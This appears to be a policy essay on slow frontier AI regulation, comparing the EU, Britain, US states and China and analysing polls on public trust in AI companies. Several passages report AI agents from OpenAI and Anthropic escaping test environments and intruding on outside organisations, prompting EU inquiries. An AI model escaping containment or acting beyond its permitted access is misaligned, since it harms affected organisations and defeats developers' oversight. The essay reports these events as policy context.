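But few opponents seem mainly concerned with frontier safety. In August, the survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, in 28% of answers, followed by quality of life at 15%. Distrust of AI or its industry appeared in 13%, and higher utility bills in 10%. Even Steinhauser's examples were mostly about jobs and energy costs. A frontier safety law would do little about either, and a data centre running a safe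 model could still deplete the local water supply.

The researchers also found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have changed how some people planned to vote. But many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so people may instead have adopted the views of candidates they already preferred. It is hard to tell which from a single survey.

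Republican voters are a clearer example of low salience. According to CBS, most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though Trump had strongly supported building data centres. If opposition to data centres near their homes changed few votes, a technical dispute about audits in California would probably have changed even fewer.

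### Why politicians moved on data centres first

Politicians responded to the anger over data centres, as Culpepper's theory would predict. Before the election, the Republican committee for Senate campaigns warned that the issue was an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, its candidate in Ohio. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some. Husted and Abbott both lost. Many of the companies that build data centres also develop frontier models, and they had the same lobbyists and White House access in the disputes over data centres and frontier safety. But they lost ground on data centres, which voters had noticed, while frontier safety bills stayed in committee.

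The two cases differ in more than salience. A state or town can refuse a building permit without waiting for Congress, and voters in many places can put the question on the ballot themselves. People can also see a data centre and read their electricity bill, whereas the danger from a frontier model is mostly a forecast. Enforcing a building ban doesn't require a team of experts. At the federal level, where these advantages matter less, public anger had not led to an enacted law on data centres by mid-November either.

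Low salience probably explains the slow pace of regulation before 2026 better than it does in the last months of that year. Until then, legislators lost few votes by ignoring frontier safety and could expect little reward for working on it. By the autumn, about 4 in 10 voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, enough to matter in a close race if even a small share of them voted on the issue. Congress had only weeks to respond before the election and was already discussing several incompatible bills.

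Some of the winners addressed both data centres and AI development. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. His voters may have cared mainly about the data centres, but they elected someone who wants to act on both.

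## How the explanations fare in places that passed laws

The European Union, China and three American states have passed binding rules on AI. In 2024 Britain promised a law on the most powerful models, but it still has none. If deliberate restraint, slow legislatures, industry influence or weak voter pressure explains the delay in Washington, it should also help explain what happened in these places.

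| Main cause of delay | Where laws should pass first | When they should pass | What would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate restraint | Where leaders do not think they are in a race that rules would lose | After leaders change their minds about the cost of rules | A strict law from a government that puts winning the race first |
| Slow legislatures | Where few people or chambers can block a bill | When one party controls every stage | Years of delay under a government with a secure majority |
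| Industry influence | Where developers provide few jobs, taxes and donations | After sponsors soften the bill | A strict law in the developers' home state |
| Weak voter pressure | Where many voters choose candidates over AI | After an accident that angers the public | A law that passes while few voters care |

None of these expectations is strict. Companies can lose a fight they would usually win, and two causes can work together. The content of a law matters too, because a binding law can require very little of developers.

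### The European Union

The EU passed its AI Act although opponents had several chances to stop it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must then agree on the same text. In the Council, a law usually needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, who together represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

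The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with the American labs. The three governments failed, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

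The EU took almost three years to move its broad AI bill from proposal to vote. The bill was already under way when frontier models became a political concern, so lawmakers could add a few articles to it. Congress lacked this advantage in 2023 because it had no such bill. Veto points probably slowed the EU down, but they did not prevent a law.

The case gives some support to the industry explanation. Most of the developers the act covers are American, and some of the strongest resistance came from governments with developers of their own. But that resistance may have been deliberate restraint by French and German leaders who simply wanted Europe to have a competitor, whether or not any company lobbied them.

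The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

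Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, Meta did not, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must still meet their legal duties some other way.

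### What the EU postponed

The EU has since delayed part of the act, but not the part about frontier models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as biometrics, education, migration and critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is built into a product such as a lift or a toy.

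The EU postponed its high-risk AI obligations after industry and member states worried that neither companies nor regulators would be ready, according to Pala (2026) in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the delay inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. The official aim was also to make Europe more competitive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

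Concern about competitiveness can lead governments to hold back deliberately, whereas readiness problems arise after a law has passed, when officials have to write guidance and companies have to rebuild their products. Legislators may have set a date without knowing how long this would take. The final deal also restored some safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that companies must still register a system in the EU's high-risk database even if they believe it is exempt.

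The Omnibus suggests that slow procedure alone does not explain slow regulation. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the same institutions that had spent three years on the AI Act finished the amendments in about seven months. Their task was narrower, and they had a deadline because the old rules would have taken effect in August without an agreement.

The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared there. Lawmakers moved quickly against a harm that any voter can understand, and in the same package postponed complicated duties that few voters follow. This fits the explanation based on voter pressure, although a ban is also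 easier to write than a system of risk management.

### Europe's first enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Fines for breaking the rules on these models can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests covered safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The office sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler,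 whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have prepared.

The July hacking incidents were the office's first hard case. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what had happened and whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. It later asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

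By early December the Commission had not fined any developer over these incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes. It may be unsure whether it can. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test environment. The act exempts some research companies do before selling a product, and the agents escaped during internal tests. But providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to do so.

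The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. A large fine for OpenAI could therefore hurt the EU's trade with the United States. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission has given in, especially as it received the latest answers only on 24 November.

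Even a determined regulator would have trouble checking what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Britain

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and said in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned bills, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft was due by the end of 2024 and a consultation a year later, but neither had appeared by the spring of 2026. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* found no AI bill in the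 speech of May 2026.

A British government with a majority can pass almost any bill that its own MPs support. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but it cannot stop them. Ministers never sent Parliament a bill to regulate frontier AI, so Parliament did not hold one up. Britain is therefore the clearest evidence against the idea that veto points explain the delay.

Ministers' reasons for the delay have changed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that the British government had put off its AI bill to align with the Trump administration, and that it feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If this is right, the American policy of restraint delayed a law in Britain as well.

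Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a different reason at Labour's conference in 2026. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid training as such.

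The copyright argument would not protect people in Britain even if Narayan were right about the law. Companies can train a model elsewhere and offer it to British customers. Getty Images, for example, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

Narayan has also kept the option of legislation open. On 23 September, he told the chair of a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but argued that no country can deal with the risks alone, because companies distribute capable models openly across borders (Narayan, 2026).

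This is a better argument than the one about copyright, but it does not rule out a national law. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in its market, and a British law could do the same. Britain is a smaller market, so it would have less leverage, and a developer might withhold a product instead of complying. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it was unlikely to get far, in Mondaq's view, because bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for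 AI models.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, at first treated AI as "largely peripheral", according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He paid more attention after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning from the government's AI Security Institute. At the end of November he called for an international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection from misuse. He asked developers to be transparent and to cooperate with the institute on testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which does not mention a bill that would require either.

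The UK government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to improve their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. So it is willing to place binding duties on organisations that AI agents might attack, but not yet on the companies that build the agents.

Deliberate restraint best explains Britain's record. Weak voter pressure may explain why ministers suffered little political damage for breaking a manifesto promise for two years. Burnham's change of tone after a visible attack fits that explanation. The industry's influence is as hard to judge as it was in Newsom's veto, because ministers wanted investment from AI companies.

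### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first frontier safety law in the United States, SB 53, even though so many developers are based there, which is hard to explain if developers simply control the outcome. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his expert group published a report in June 2025 that favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it in September.

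New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, on the condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's. The two laws now look like this:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Same |
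| Companies with the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents | Broadly the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

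Both laws are weaker than earlier proposals. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. It also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The New York bill passed the legislature with a similar ban and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The deal with Hochul removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

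California and New York mainly require developers to state how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they state, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, while the EU's limit is 3%. These laws contradict the claim that the industry can block binding rules, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that sponsors must make substantial concessions to get a law past a governor who worries about the industry.

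Illinois's law, SB 315, however, adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement a year earlier. Sponsors may find it easier to add a duty once companies already have to comply with the other duties in another state. Connecticut chose a narrower law that covers internal reporting of risks and protection for whistleblowers.

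The three states provide the best evidence for the procedural explanation. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three, and none of these legislatures routinely faces a hurdle like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. SB 53 became law in a single year. But members of the same party also tend to agree with one another, so it is hard to tell whether the bills passed because fewer people could block them or because fewer wanted to. Many other states with one-party control have passed no frontier safety law.

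Voter pressure doesn't explain the California and New York bills well. Legislators passed both in 2025, before the strongest backlash against data centres and before the hacking incidents of 2026. Determined sponsors seem to have been enough to pass them. Low salience may still help explain why the bills were modest, as Culpepper's theory would suggest.

Congress also looks less likely to override the state laws than it did in the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of the three main frontier AI bills now before Congress would preempt stronger state laws.

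### China

China adopted binding rules for generative AI sooner than any of these places. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. No legislature had to vote on them, so they went from draft to binding rules in four months.

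The measures require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep their services from producing content that threatens state power or national unity. They also cover discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Regulators reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

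A Chinese standards committee described what such an assessment involves in a technical document published in February 2024. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern content and individual rights. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. This is a real test before release, which neither California nor New York requires, but it mostly measures what a model says, so a model that is able to break into a computer network could still pass.

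The measures do not apply to research and development that a company keeps from the public. They would therefore mostly not cover an accident like OpenAI's in July, although China's general cybersecurity laws could still apply. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 discusses loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

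China's speed supports the view that governments with fewer veto points make rules faster, at least when leaders want them. The subject of the rules shows that the leaders most wanted control over information. Officials also softened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version asks them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its drafters did not send it to the legislature in either year. Because the government can issue rules in four months, this delay looks like deliberate restraint.

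The Chinese case also weakens the argument that binding rules would make a country's AI developers fall behind. Chinese companies had to pass a government assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public, and they continued to compete with American developers. This does not show that stricter safety rules would have no drawbacks.

### How much the comparison can settle

Six governments are too few to isolate one cause, especially when they differ in many ways that might matter. China has no competitive national elections, Britain has few veto points and the EU has few frontier developers. If the EU had hosted OpenAI and Google, its member governments might have fought the AI Act as hard as France fought parts of it. The six also did not decide independently. New York copied much of California's law, and Britain reportedly waited for the US government.

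The answer also depends on what counts as a law. China leads if any binding rule for AI services counts. If the rule must require developers to reduce catastrophic risk, and not only to publish what they do about it, the EU has the strongest claim, though it has not yet shown that it will use its powers.

Narayan gave an example of this problem in his October speech. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That year Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The EU's AI Office has better tools than those inspectors, while California depends on its attorney general to bring cases. Neither has been at work long enough for anyone to measure whether developers behave more safely as a result.

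Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may again move faster than Congress. If one-party control explains why states pass frontier safety laws, several of the six should pass them in 2027 or 2028. If they pass only limits on data centres, voter pressure would be the better explanation.

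## How far trust in AI companies and in government has fallen

AI regulation depends on the government to write rules and on companies to follow them, and most Americans have little trust in either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a survey of 24–27 September 2026 that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively.

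These figures show that trust is low, but not that it has fallen. Measuring a fall requires asking the same question at least twice, and few pollsters have done that for AI developers.

### Four things that polls call trust

Institutional trust is the belief that an organisation is competent and will act in the public's interest. Pollsters also ask whether people trust what a chatbot tells them, which is a separate question. Someone may rely on ChatGPT for recipes and still think OpenAI is reckless. People can also trust a company more than its chief executive, or distrust both without thinking the government would do a better job.

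The table shows the share of Americans who expressed each kind of trust. The figures on trust in AI's answers come from two Quinnipiac University polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full answers to its two questions. The other repeated questions come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, and from Gallup's yearly survey on institutions, as reported by The Washington Times (2023) and Gallup (2026).

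| Whom or what people trust | Answers counted as trust | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from AI (Quinnipiac) | "Almost all" or "most of the time" | 22%, April 2025 | 21%, March 2026 |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | At least "some" confidence | 32%, August 2024 | 33%, February 2026 |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | "A lot" or "some" | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |
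| Large technology companies in general (Gallup) | At least "quite a lot" of confidence | 26%, 2023 | 20%, June 2026 |
| Leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) | "A lot" or "some" | Not asked | 24%, September 2026 |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | At least "some" confidence | 29%, August 2024 | 25%, February 2026 |

The pollsters offered respondents different answer choices, so the rows are not a ranking. Gallup's figure for large technology companies, for example, would be much higher if it included people with "some" confidence.

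Trust in AI's answers has stayed low since Quinnipiac first asked about it, even though the share of people who use AI to research things has risen from 37% to 51%. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, found the early result "reassuring", since chatbots make things up. Low trust in AI's answers may be good judgement.

Pew's surveys also found low and flat confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup recorded a small drop in trust in businesses that use AI, though it remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers any business, so respondents might have been thinking of a bank or an insurer rather than a company that trains models. The clearest decline in the table is the six-point fall for large technology companies, but that category includes firms that people know mainly for phones or online shopping.

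There is no trend data on trust in the leaders of AI companies. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked whether AI development was being led by people and organisations who represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% thought so, 37% thought not, and 54% didn't know enough to say. The 37% can't be compared with the 74% who expressed distrust in September 2026, because a leader can fail to represent someone's interests and still be trustworthy. Most people in 2025 also had not formed a view, so some may have moved from no opinion to a bad one rather than losing trust they once had.

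In another one-time poll, which Reuters/Ipsos finished on 20 September 2026, 73% of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many also doubted that the companies could regulate themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll a week later, 86% wanted to require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and 9% were opposed.

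Confidence in the government to regulate AI fell between 2024 and 2026, though Pew describes the change as slight. The share of people with no confidence rose from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" confidence stayed at 41%.

### Democrats and Republicans changed places

The small changes in the national figures hide much larger ones within the parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting people who lean towards a party as members of it:

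| | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Government, Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, and many people seem to have answered the question about government with the current administration in mind. Confidence in companies shifted in the same directions, but by less, and the opposing shifts cancelled out in the total.

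Other polls found the same reversal. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that between late 2024 and July 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure barely changed, at 46%. Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026.

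The switch in trust in government may have come early in Trump's term. By March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to another Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites. In February 2026, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government on AI, which leaves at most 39% with some. Republicans may have lost trust over those eleven months, but we can't tell because the two surveys worded their questions differently.

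### Trust in government since 1958

Americans had lost much of their trust in the federal government long before pollsters asked about AI. In 1958, when the National Election Study first asked, 73% said they trusted Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. That share rose to 77% in 1964, then fell to 53% by 1972 and 36% by 1974 (Pew Research Center, 2025). The decline coincided with the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal.

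The decline since then has been slower and less regular. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Government* put trust in government at 20% and noted that it had changed very little since George W. Bush's second term. The latest reading, from September 2025, is 17%, down from 22% a year earlier. Among Democrats it is 9%, according to *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025).

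Americans have less confidence in Congress, which would have to write a federal AI law, than in almost any other institution. In Gallup's June 2026 survey, 9% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 17% for big business and 27% for the presidency. Confidence in the presidency depends heavily on party, with a 70-point gap between Republicans and Democrats.

### Views of AI itself

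Several of the steepest changes that pollsters have recorded are in attitudes toward AI itself rather than the companies. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of people who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. They recruited their 5,154 respondents from online panels rather than at random, then weighted the answers to match the population, so their exact figures are less certain than Pew's or Gallup's. The 11-point rise is still hard to dismiss if they used the same method both times.

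The Bentley-Gallup surveys go back further and show that attitudes toward AI improved before they worsened. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, so a poll that started in 2025 would have recorded only the worsening.

Views can also change within weeks. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. By early October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll later that month, 57% called AI bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

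### Other countries

Trust in government is higher in some countries than in the United States. In Edelman's 2026 survey, 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, according to IPS Journal. Edelman's American figure is much higher than Pew's 17%, partly because Pew asks whether people trust the government most or all of the time. The higher-trust group includes Sweden, so the divide is not simply between the West and everywhere else.

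Gallup's surveys in about 140 countries and territories since 2006 are also evidence against a worldwide loss of confidence in institutions. FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands* reports that confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks is higher in the median country than it was 20 years ago.

People in the four countries that IPS Journal names are also far more excited about AI than Americans are, and the journal's commentator thinks the two facts are connected. Few people can judge a developer's safety claims, so they have to decide whether someone competent is checking. If they trust the government, they can assume it will step in when a product is dangerous, but without that trust every new technology looks riskier. The commentator makes a similar argument about vaccines. The share of Americans who thought vaccination extremely important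 fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, which the commentator attributes more to declining trust in institutions than to new evidence about vaccines.

The mechanism is plausible, but four countries picked to illustrate it are weak evidence. India and Nigeria have young populations and differ from the United States in many other ways that could make people hopeful about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report a broader comparison, in which many of 24 other countries were less concerned about AI than the United States. A better test would check across all of those countries whether concern is lowest where trust in government is highest.

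### Is it distrust of institutions in general?

Trust in AI companies probably started low largely because people distrust institutions in general. When only about a quarter of people have much confidence in the average institution, a new industry is unlikely to get the benefit of the doubt.

A general decline in trust in institutions does not explain well why confidence in large technology companies has fallen since 2023. Gallup's average confidence rating for American institutions was 26% in 2023, a record low, and 27% in 2026, according to Lifeway Research. Over the same period, confidence in big business rose from 14% to 17%, while confidence in large technology companies fell six points. Something must have hurt technology companies that did not hurt institutions as a whole, but Gallup's question does not show whether it was AI.

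A general loss of trust doesn't explain why Democrats became more distrustful while Republicans, whose party had just won the White House, became less so. Technology executives had also drawn closer to Trump, and some Democrats may have judged the companies by that. If so, the partisan shift would partly be a reaction to what the companies did.

### The memory of social media

Many Americans feel they have already seen this happen with social media. Social media companies grew quickly with little regulation, and billions of people were using their products by the time the public learned about the effects on children and privacy. As Rep. Liccardo complained, Congress would repeat the mistake by again waiting for documented harm. Some of the same companies are involved in AI, since Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Musk's AI business is tied to X.

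If this memory affected people's trust in particular companies, they should trust the heads of social media firms less on AI than other executives. CNBC asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, 29% trusted Zuckerberg and 30% trusted Musk, compared with 31% for Altman and 35% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the most trusted of the nine. Common Dreams (2026) reports that more than two-thirds also distrusted Amodei, whose company has never run a social network.

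The differences are small, so young people do not seem to single out social media executives. Their experience with social media may still have taught them to distrust the whole technology industry, including Altman and Amodei. But the poll would look much the same if they distrusted all powerful executives for unrelated reasons. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would need to ask the same people about executives in other industries, such as car makers or banks.

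Some of the distrust certainly predates the recent conduct of AI developers. Confidence in large technology companies was already at a new low in July 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Fear for jobs

Of the possible causes, rising fear of job losses best matches the timing of the change in attitudes to AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. In the same surveys, the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points. Gallup found that the share who expected job losses rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026, after hardly changing for two years.

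The changes were especially large among people aged 18 to 29, many of whom are looking for their first proper job:

| Ages 18–29 (Gallup) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 62% | 75% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| Do not trust businesses at all to do so | 29% | 41% |

These figures do not show that individual young people lost trust because they feared for their jobs. The same generation grew up with social media, which could also explain why the young are the most distrustful. Job fears alone seem insufficient to explain the decline. The share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected job losses rose by nine points, to 84%, so if job fears were the only cause, trust should have fallen sharply among them too. Gallup instead found that the loss of trust was concentrated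 among younger adults.

In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Most were not, and workers seem to worry mostly about AI's effect on the economy and other people's prospects.

Pew's results suggest that job fears have changed opinions of the technology more than opinions of the companies. Confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly was the same in February 2026 as in August 2024, although people had become much more pessimistic about work in between. This makes some sense, because someone who loses a job to safe software has good reason to dislike AI without thinking that anyone was careless.

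### What the developers did

AI companies gave the public specific reasons for distrust in 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will put in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under a revised policy that took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

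Anthropic had a defensible reason for the change, since it faced the same competitive pressure that lab employees later cited when they asked for the government's help. But the change confirmed critics' point that a company can withdraw voluntary commitments when keeping them puts it at a disadvantage.

The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were more serious because they affected companies that had not agreed to take part in any test. These two leading developers had failed to contain their models. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

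We cannot conclude from the surveys that these events led the 74% to distrust AI leaders. Pew finished its interviews on 23 February, the day before Anthropic's policy took effect, and has not published a repeat of its question on companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its second survey on 19 July, before OpenAI and Anthropic had told the public what their agents had done. Its finding that people had not become more pessimistic about AI since the winter is therefore useful mainly as a baseline.

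Pollsters asked only a few questions both before and after the incidents, and none was about trust in developers. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53% in its September poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March, but the September poll alone has a margin of error of 3 points. Together with the improvement Navigator found in October, these results suggest that the intrusions did not turn many more people against AI as a technology.

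They may still have damaged the companies' reputation, since someone can find a chatbot as useful as before and conclude that its maker is careless. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Fewer had probably heard about Anthropic's revised policy. In May, three months after the change, Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 prominent companies in the Axios Harris reputation poll, so a widespread sense of betrayal seems unlikely.

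People who explain their distrust in their own words tend to give general reasons. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations with Americans about AI, nearly a third brought up corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms. Their concerns included profit motives and a lack of transparency. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents like those involved in the intrusions.

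The Rutgers team interviewed people from 5 July to 1 August, and the news about OpenAI's agents broke partway through. The team could compare answers from before and after the news to see whether anger rose. People who answer a survey early often differ from those who answer late, but the researchers could adjust for some of that. Quinnipiac could also ask again about the leaders of AI companies in the same words, ideally both before and after the next accident.

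## How people judge the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation

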